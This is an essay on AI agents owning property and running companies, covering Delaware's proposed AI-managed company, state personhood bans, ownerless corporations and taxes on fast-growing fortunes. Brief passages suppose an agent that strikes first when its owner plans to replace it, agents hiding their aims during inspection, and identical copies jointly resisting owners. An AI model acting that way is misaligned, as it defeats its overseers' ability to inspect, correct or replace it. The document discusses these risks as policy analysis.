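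The Mamluks' seizure of power resembles the danger that Salib and Goldstein describe, in which an owner plans to replace an agent and the agent attacks first. The Mamluks took power when their position was under threat, rather than being granted it because that was profitable. They could take it because they had weapons, had trained together and were loyal to one another.

The Mamluks were not exactly property by then, since masters normally freed them at the end of their training, and senior ones received pay and income from land. Hoel and Aguirre could therefore cite the case as a warning against giving rights to a capable group. Salib and Goldstein could reply that the trouble started when the heir threatened to take away what the Mamluks already had.

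After the coup, the new rulers mostly kept their own sons out of the ranks and still replaced themselves with boys they bought, trained and freed. The law of slavery stayed in force for more than 250 years, but the owners were now former slaves.

### Why agents may need no share

The models of slavery assume that the worker wants things for himself and that the owner can't change what he wants. As with the comparison to Russian serfs, this may not hold for AI agents, because a developer can retrain one that shirks. The shop agents that Anthropic and Andon Labs tested gave away a lot of money, but nothing suggests that a share of the profits would have made them more careful.

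Copying also makes supervision cheaper. Each overseer could watch only a limited number of people, but an inspection of one model covers every copy of it. If a thorough inspection costs $20 million a year and 10,000 owners split the bill, each pays $2,000. If an agent earns $1 million a year, offering it a fifth of its earnings would cost its owner $200,000. Like Ines's offer, this would pay only if it raised the agent's earnings by about a quarter.

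Both advantages depend on developers knowing their agents' aims. An agent that hid its aims during inspection could still do the kind of damage Fenoaltea's slaveholders feared. If one copy of an agent had a reason to resist its owner, identical copies would probably have it too, which would make them more like the Mamluks than like isolated potters.

Pressure for rights could also come from people who are attached to an agent. The men in Doepke and Tertilt's model care about their daughters, and few people feel that way about trading software. But Alexander and colleagues ask what courts will do when people want to marry a companion robot, leave it an inheritance or set it free, none of which is legally possible with an object. They think treating AI systems as objects is adequate for those of 2025 but may become untenable for very humanlike ones, because judges would have to make increasingly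 contradictory rulings.

Alexander and colleagues cite slavery as a warning. American law treated slaves as persons in some respects and objects in others, and they argue that these extreme contradictions ultimately led to war. Roman law had a similar mixture for centuries without such a war, so legal contradictions don't always bring down the system that creates them.

### Delaware's company run by an agent

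The most concrete proposal to let agents handle property would create something like a modern peculium. In July 2025 Delaware's governor signed a resolution telling the state's AI commission to design a supervised trial for AI agents (BillSponsor, *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7*, 2025). Senator Stephanie Hansen said the trial would test the use of agents "in corporate governance" (Delaware News).

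A June 2026 draft bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a type of company called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Each AIC would have an AI agent as its manager and exactly one owner, called the member.

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) made the public case for the AIC in July. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the private side of the project, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue that banning such companies is unlikely to work, since the activity would move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. A company with a name and a bank balance gives the victims of an agent's mistakes somebody to sue. Roman suppliers also wanted to be able to claim against the peculium, the assets a master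 let a slave manage.

The trial would last 30 months, and each company could run for at most 24. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice would decide which companies to admit and could exempt a company from particular state rules. Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who owns it, that the state does not endorse it and when the test will end. AICs could not engage in banking.

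### What the owner would keep

The draft divides control between the agent and the owner as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Daily business, such as what to buy and sell | The agent |
| Which agent manages the company, and whether to retrain it | The owner |
| When to pay out profits | The agent or the owner, but only the owner can receive them |
| Whether the company sues somebody | The owner |
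| Whether to close the company | The owner, a court or the state official running the trial |

When the company closes, the owner gets whatever remains after the company's debts are paid. The agent must obey the operating agreement, which sets out how the company works, but only the company and its owner can enforce it. An agent promised part of the profits would therefore have no way to claim them. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, but under the June draft only the owner can start a case in the company's name.

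Residual control would stay with the owner, who could change or replace the agent or shut the company down. The state would also gain some control. Applicants to the trial must swear that they can terminate the agent, and the official in charge could immediately suspend a company on reasonable suspicion that it was breaking the law or harming the public interest.

Real authority would still shift towards agents, as it did in Omar's case. The draft defines an AI agent as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention", so Mei, who approves every trade, probably couldn't use an AIC. She could run an ordinary company, but people remain responsible for wrongs they commit themselves, so approving a harmful trade might make her personally liable. Omar's distance from individual trades would protect him, except in cases of fraud, wilful law-breaking or business that he should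 have known was outside the company's stated purpose. If owners like Omar already grow faster, this protection would add to their lead.

It is unclear how well the law would protect owners from an AIC's debts. An owner has to keep an AIC "adequately capitalized", which requires, among other things, that its assets exceed its debts by a minimum that the Secretary of State sets. The owner must add money when the company falls short, and creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC with $1 million loses a lawsuit for $5 million. Another clause protects the owner from the company's debts, but on a literal reading, the duty to add money would make the owner pay them. Lawmakers would probably have to resolve this conflict before many investors trusted the protection.

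### Who is asking for it

The people pushing for the AIC are mainly officials, lawyers and businesspeople. Spotlight Delaware reported that the bill's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, expects firms to join the trial to get the liability shield. Patibanda-Sanchez pointed to the fees. Taxes and fees on companies already bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue.

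In April the investor Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the trial. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the trial. Stan noted a conflict of interest in the July article, because one of its writers would help run the trial and the other founded the firm building it.

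The supporters Spotlight Delaware quotes are concerned with fees, accountability and protection for owners. None argues that agents deserve property or would work harder if they had some. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the idea, said that agents already make transactions and no one is clearly responsible for their mistakes. These concerns fit the Roman pattern better than the models in which a share rewards effort.

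According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer about the proposal on 26 October. Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI projects. The law professor Andrew Baker called the liability shield too generous. Meyer's office was reviewing the letter.

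In November, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, 2026) described a state's plan to let AI set up and operate businesses with only one human. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced Delaware's draft bill and that legislators didn't expect to consider it until 2027. The bill would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax.

The draft would also shield many of the companies' records from the state's freedom of information law. Government Technology reported that Callahan had promised the public would be involved "from the start". If the records stay closed, outsiders will have to rely on the committee's reports to learn whether companies run by agents outgrow others.

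### Many small companies

Even if owners keep control, companies like these could change which owners grow fastest. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank asks who would pay when an AI entity causes harm. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises his argument, which begins with how little such entities cost to create. Because the cost is almost nothing, an owner can split one business into many, each with very little money.

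Suppose Omar has a company with $10 million that runs 100 agents, and one agent causes $5 million of damage. The victims can collect all of it. If he puts each agent in its own company with $100,000, they can collect only $100,000 and lose the other $4.9 million. Splitting the business into 20 companies of five agents each would protect him nearly as well, since each company would have $500,000 and the victims would still lose $4.5 million. A minimum capital requirement for each company doesn't help much if an owner can have as many companies as he likes.

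Zucca also worries that many of these companies would use the same model. If a defect made all 100 agents cause $5 million of damage each at the same time, the victims would be owed $500 million and the companies would have $10 million between them. Insurance depends on accidents happening at different times, so it would work poorly here. Only the developer could prevent such a defect, but under current rules it would bear a small fraction of the cost.

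Zucca compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Lenders usually have to keep at least 5% of the risk so that they still care whether the loans are good. Zucca calculates that AI developers would have to bear close to 100% of whatever the firms using the model can't pay. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, the developer should bear the full harm that its defects cause.

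Ordinary capital rules would give developers little reason to prevent the rarest failures. Insurance regulators commonly require enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, or all but one year in 200. A developer that reduced a defect's risk of causing a disaster from once in 1,000 years to once in 10,000 would still have to hold as much capital, so it would save nothing.

Zucca would add together the liabilities of all the entities that one person controls, so that splitting a business would not reduce what its owner owes. He would also make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold the money to pay. Without such rules, an owner who delegated to hundreds of tiny companies would keep the profits and leave others to bear much of the damage. Suppose Omar does this and pays 0.2% of his assets a year for the harm his agents do, while careful owners pay 2%. If both earn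 10% a year before these payments, after 20 years Omar would be 39% richer than a careful owner who started with the same wealth.

Delaware's trial would limit this at first, since owners would need the committee's approval and would have to apply separately for each new use of an agent. But Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC into ordinary law if the trial goes well, and owners might then no longer need the committee's approval.

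### States that refuse personhood

Other states have moved in the opposite direction, and more are considering bans on AI personhood. Alexander and colleagues cite Utah's as a recent example of a law stating that AI systems are not persons. The measures differ in what they forbid:

| State | Measure | What it forbids or would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Statute, 2022 | Granting personhood to AI, animals, objects or parts of the environment |
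| North Dakota | Statute, 2023 | Counting AI, animals, objects or parts of the environment as a "person" in state law |
| Utah | Statute (H.B. 249), 2024 | Any government body granting or recognising the personhood of AI, as well as of animals, plants, land and water |
| Ohio | Bill (H.B. 469), introduced 2025 | AI owning property, holding accounts or managing a company |
| Kentucky | Bill, announced September 2026 | Treating AI as a person, or using it as a shield from criminal liability |

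Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative, proposed the Kentucky bill (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Its second part targets owners, since only a human or a company could want such a shield.

These statutes would not obviously stop an AIC, because in Delaware's draft the company is the legal person and the agent is its manager. Alexander and colleagues similarly argue that when lawmakers appear to give a river rights, the new legal person is really an organisation of people with duties towards the river. Utah could refuse to recognise an agent as a person and still let a Delaware company sign contracts in Salt Lake City, as American states ordinarily do with each other's companies. Ohio's bill goes further and would forbid the agent to manage the company.

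Hoel fears that company status would be a first step towards full rights. Alexander and colleagues think the law doesn't allow this, because the rights it creates for companies cannot be upgraded into those it recognises in human beings. Their argument is good on legal doctrine but weaker on politics, since voters who had dealt with AI-run companies for years might not care much about the distinction.

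### Companies without an owner

Humans would lose residual control of a company if it had no owner, and some owners might want this. Fagan describes a program that prepares simple tax returns. If tax authorities can't trace its owner, they can't tax its profits, so it can undercut rivals that pay tax. Cowen imagined people setting up an agent to serve them and then renouncing ownership for the same reason.

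Suppose two such services each earn 10% a year and reinvest everything, but one pays a 21% tax on its profits. After 30 years, the untaxed one would be 78% larger. Selection would then favour agents without owners, even though no legislature had given them rights. Fagan suggests letting whoever captures such an agent keep it, and paying a bounty where the agent isn't worth the trouble of capturing.

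Delaware's draft leaves little room for this. It treats an AIC as a partnership for state tax, so the AIC's profits count as its owner's. It also bars one AIC from owning another. If an AIC's only owner dies or goes bankrupt, the AIC must close unless someone else takes over ownership.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed something much closer to what Hoel and Aguirre fear. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* describes a Financial Times article in which Milei called for a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would run, with no human shareholder, owner or director. No human would have a claim to its profits. Existing arrangements, such as Wyoming's law for organisations run by software, still assume that a human is involved somewhere.

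## Whether rules on owners can limit selection among them

A ban on AI property would rule out the ownerless corporation that Milei proposed, but Rosa's fortune would still grow by 9% a year and Tom's by 5%. To keep a few owners from ending up with nearly everything, a government would also need a rule that binds owners.

The table shows how some possible rules would change the gap between Rosa and Tom. Before any rule, both earn 10% on their money. Rosa reinvests 90% of what she keeps, and Tom reinvests half.

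| Rule | Rosa's growth | Tom's growth | Years until Rosa is ten times as rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 5% | 62 |
| One-third tax on Rosa's returns only | 6% | 5% | 243 |
| One-third tax on everyone's returns | 6% | 3.3% | 90 |
| Human approval of every decision, cutting all returns to 8% | 7.2% | 4% | 76 |
| Liability for agents' harm, costing Rosa 1 point of return | 8.1% | 5% | 79 |
| Competition law, costing Rosa 2 points of return | 7.2% | 5% | 111 |

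The tax rows are simple arithmetic. The last three rows also depend on guesses about how much each rule would reduce an owner's returns, so they only illustrate how the rules work. Rosa still ends up ten times as rich in every row.

### Taxing the faster fortune

Taxing Rosa alone slows her most, but a government couldn't pick her out at the start, when she and Tom both have $100 million. A progressive tax charges higher rates on larger fortunes, so it would affect her only after she had pulled ahead. If it began once she was three times as rich as Tom, she would be ten times as rich after about 156 years. The threshold would also have to rise with total wealth. If it stayed at $1 billion, Tom would cross it after 47 years and start paying too.

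Rosa might respond by spending less. If she spent nothing and paid the one-third tax from the start, her fortune would grow by 6.7% a year and she would need 146 years instead of 243. A 50% tax would limit even an owner who spends nothing to Tom's 5% growth. But the fortune of an owner who spends all their returns doesn't grow at all, and only a tax that took everything Rosa wanted to reinvest would keep her level with that owner.

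The type of tax also matters. If Rosa and Tom kept reinvesting the same shares, a tax on consumption would leave the 62 years unchanged, because it would only reduce what they could buy with the rest. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare this and other taxes in a model where machines can do all essential work. They find that a tax on the use of AI models soon stops mattering, because software becomes abundant and most income goes to the owners of scarce physical capital such as chips and robots.

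In their model, a capital tax that pays for a basic income evens out incomes but leaves ownership as unequal as before. For Rosa and Tom, a tax on the richer owner also narrows the gap in wealth. The results differ because, without any policy, everybody's capital in the model grows at the same rate, so no owner outgrows another. The model is a useful guide to who receives income, but it can't show how a tax affects economic selection.

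Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, which would give everybody a right to part of the income from capital. Nobody could sell or accumulate these rights, since otherwise Rosa could buy Tom's. This would guarantee everyone a minimum share of that income, but only if the capital behind the rights grew as fast as private fortunes. If a public fund held 40% of all capital and paid out half its returns, while all private owners' wealth grew as fast as Rosa's, the fund would hold about 9% after 50 years. One proposal Growiec and colleagues discuss would avoid this by making large firms hand over part of their stock market value to such a fund.

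### Limiting delegation

The closest precedent for a rule on delegation is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which imagines human minds that run as software and pay specialised programs to do more and more of their thinking. People who prefer to do their own arithmetic and manage their own lives gradually lose out to people who outsource everything. Bostrom considers a ban on outsourcing crude, because it would also stop the outsourcing that does the most good. He would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise people who do these things themselves.

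Mei is a hobbyist in this sense. She approves every trade, earns 8% and spends nothing. A tax of 11% on returns from unsupervised agents would cut Rosa's growth to 8%, so Mei would keep up with her. But the tax would have to rise as agents improved, to about 70% if Rosa's agent earned 30% and Mei still earned 8%.

A ban on unsupervised agents would cut Rosa's growth to 7.2%, so Mei would outgrow her. Selection would continue, but it would favour the thriftiest owners instead of the ones who delegate most.

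Present taxes instead encourage automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that payroll taxes apply only to human labour, so a firm that replaces its staff with machines may pay less tax.

Hoel and Aguirre's proposal that a natural person should keep control of every AI system wouldn't change the figures in the table if checking the balance once a year counted as control. A strict version might require a person to check each decision. If Rosa's agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and one person can check 50, she needs 20 people. At $100,000 each, they cost $2 million a year, or 2% of her $100 million. Once she has $1 billion, the agent can make the same number of larger trades, and the checks cost her only 0.2%. Small owners would therefore pay a larger share of their wealth unless the amount of checking rose with the money at stake.

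### Liability and competition law

Liability slows an owner's growth only to the extent that the owner was profiting from harm to others. If Rosa gains a percentage point of return each year from damage by her agents that somebody else pays for, making her pay removes that point, but if her agents harm nobody, her growth stays at 9%. Liability still helps careful owners compete with reckless ones, especially if lawmakers also stop owners from using many small companies to avoid it, as Zucca proposes.

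Competition law could stop Rosa from losing money on purpose to ruin a rival, as in Schaffer's example, and could remove profits that depend on a monopoly. But it limits a firm's power in a market, and Rosa could spread her fortune across many markets. She could own a twentieth of every firm in 50 industries without dominating any industry.

### Owners who can leave

All these rules assume that owners stay where the rules apply. In 2026, California voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the net worth of billionaires who lived there on 1 January. Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) reports that about 53% of voters opposed it. Even if it had passed, a one-time tax would have had little effect on selection. If Rosa paid it, the tenfold lead would be delayed by about 16 months.

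The campaign is better evidence on whether a state can pass and collect such a tax. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had started moving away before the residency date. Brin also gave more than $100 million to the campaign against the tax, and opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters. Money may not have decided the vote, because the state's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, also opposed the tax and warned that rich residents would leave.

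Economists disagreed about how much such departures mattered. A Hoover Institution paper estimated that nearly 30% of the tax base had already left and that the state would suffer a net loss of $38.9 billion, because it would no longer collect income tax from the departing billionaires. A National Bureau of Economic Research paper, co-written by one of the measure's drafters, estimated that the tax could raise about $100 billion. It found that California's income tax takes only about 0.2% of billionaires' wealth each year, so the state had little income tax to lose. If that is right, the existing tax barely affects selection either, since taking 0.2 percentage points off Rosa's growth rate would lengthen her 62 years only to 65.

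Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed to stay in California for eight years. In return, Meta gave him non-voting shares that he could sell to pay a wealth tax without losing control of the company. Such a tax can therefore make an owner poorer without reducing the owner's power over a company and its AI agents.

Billionaires also put a countermeasure on the ballot, Proposition 42, which bans new taxes on financial assets. Voters narrowly approved it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections for their wealth* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) describes it as a new obstacle to future wealth taxes. The campaign therefore left California with less power to tax large fortunes than before.

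A company can change its legal home more easily than a billionaire can change residence. The state where an American company registers mostly sets the rules for its internal governance, even if the company operates elsewhere. In early 2024, a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) reports that Delaware gained a net four large public companies from other states in 2022 and 2023, but lost a net 11 between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2025. Its share of new stock market listings fell from over 80% to 75%. Dell's shareholders have approved moving its legal home to Texas, according to Law360's *Dell Shareholders Approve Legal Move To Texas*.

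These numbers are small, and the timing doesn't prove that the ruling caused the moves. But they fit the idea that people who run companies look for looser rules. A state that required a person to approve every trade might lose companies in the same way, and some might move to Delaware if it adopted its plan for companies run by agents.

States that attract companies with loose rules can also tighten them later. The 2026 Newsday column *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* predicts that the election of a Democratic governor in Texas will weaken the technology executives who have pushed to give company insiders more power.

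Governments can also tax things that can't move abroad. Rosa can move to another country, but her agents still need customers and data centres. Growiec and colleagues discuss taxing land and electricity, basing firms' payments into a public fund on their domestic sales, and selling permits before anyone builds new chips or robots. A tax on land alone wouldn't raise enough, because less than 5% of all income comes from natural resources, and even a very high tax on them would take little from most fortunes.

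### Selection among states

If one country limits its fastest-growing owners and another doesn't, selection could act on the countries. Suppose two countries start equally rich, and all their owners behave like Rosa. One country taxes its owners so that their wealth grows 6% a year instead of 9%, and spends the money on public services. The other leaves growth at 9%. After 50 years, the second country has 80% of the combined wealth.

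Bostrom expects that whenever only some powers restrain themselves, selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level". He adds that governments might foresee this and drop their rules long before they had fallen behind.

The result depends on how the first country uses the tax. If it invested the revenue at a 10% return instead of spending it, its total wealth would grow by about 9.3% in the first year, slightly faster than its rival's, because Rosa would have less to spend. The country would keep up, but its government would own about 82% of its wealth after 50 years, so the growth of a single public owner would have replaced selection among private ones.

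Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could reliably control selection. *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which has effective control over matters such as taxation. It could be a world government, a stable alliance, or a shared moral code that people enforce. One measure he suggests is for the singleton to restrict the ownership rights of beings that lack the qualities he wants to protect, which resembles a ban on AIs owning property.

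Assadi, who favours AI property rights, is less sure that anyone could do this. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farmers won the fights over land.

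Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation between separate powers, or weapons that favour defence so strongly that a country can safely ignore its competitors. He doesn't estimate how likely they are. If each had a 30% chance of arising when the ones before it had not, there would be a 34% chance that none would arise.

Cooperation on taxes looks harder than the agreement to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because the more countries tax large fortunes, the more a tax haven gains by staying out. Assadi mentions the idea of countries depositing large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty. This would deter members from cheating, but it wouldn't make a haven join.

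A country strong enough to defend itself could keep its taxes without a treaty, though its share of world wealth would fall. Bostrom would still count this as a great loss, because the growth-seekers would take resources that others could have put to better use.

### What control would cost

Preventing this loss of what people value, which Assadi calls value erosion, may not be feasible. He would measure the problem's tractability by how much the best achievable effort would lower its probability. People who think history is shaped more by competition than by decisions have the most reason to worry about value erosion, but also the most reason to doubt that their decisions could prevent it.

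Trying to limit selection among owners could also be dangerous. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a worldwide totalitarian state could last a very long time, because it would have no rivals to fall behind if it stagnated and its rulers would have no outside example of a better way of living. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would raise the risk of permanent oppression.

Carlsmith lists what stopping the most growth-hungry competitors might involve, including bans on creating agents with such values and limits on reproduction, technical progress and military power. He compares such control to the Greek god Cronus eating his children so that they could not overthrow him. People who call for it tend to picture their favourite version, but Carlsmith points out that they might get something much worse, either a tyranny or a world that stops learning, as guilds and monopolies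 sometimes do when nobody can challenge them. He would still constrain competitors that want only to grow.

Rules on owners differ greatly in how much information they take to enforce. A tax office can collect a tax on returns without knowing what any agent did, but enforcing a limit on delegation requires checking how owners make their decisions. A government that could check this for every owner would know a great deal about everyone's business, so a moderate tax is the safer choice if it slows selection enough.

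### Leaving room for competition

Moderate competition among many human owners may be acceptable, or even good. Assadi doesn't count competition that people set up on purpose, such as businesses competing for customers, as an evolutionary future. Many countries keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi doubts they will stay free to do so if technical progress slows, because selection would then have time to act.

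Competition also has benefits that a world government might lose. Robin Hanson, an economist whom Assadi cites, suspects that a government without rivals would decay, as old firms do. Bostrom accepts that growth-seekers can benefit everyone else if they add enough to total wealth.

Bostrom doubts that people would protect what they value if there were no rules. A million people might all want a future in which people still run their own affairs, but each knows that their own money makes almost no difference, so they spend it on something else. This is a reason for a tax but not for ending competition.

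A modest tax would help preserve the rough equality that Millidge thinks cooperation needs. If the tax cut Rosa's growth to 6%, she would need 486 years instead of 123 to match the combined wealth of a hundred people like Tom, which would give them much longer to join forces against her.

Inheritance would also limit selection if chance decided which heirs were patient, because the patient half would start each generation with 50% of all wealth. A tax that cut their growth to 6% would leave them with 57% after 30 years, before the next inheritance, instead of 75%. Selection would then stay limited unless owners left their money in trusts whose agents reinvest forever, which a government could prevent by limiting how long such trusts may last. Even if agents raised returns to 30%, the one-third tax would hold the patient half to about 68% before each inheritance, instead of 95%.
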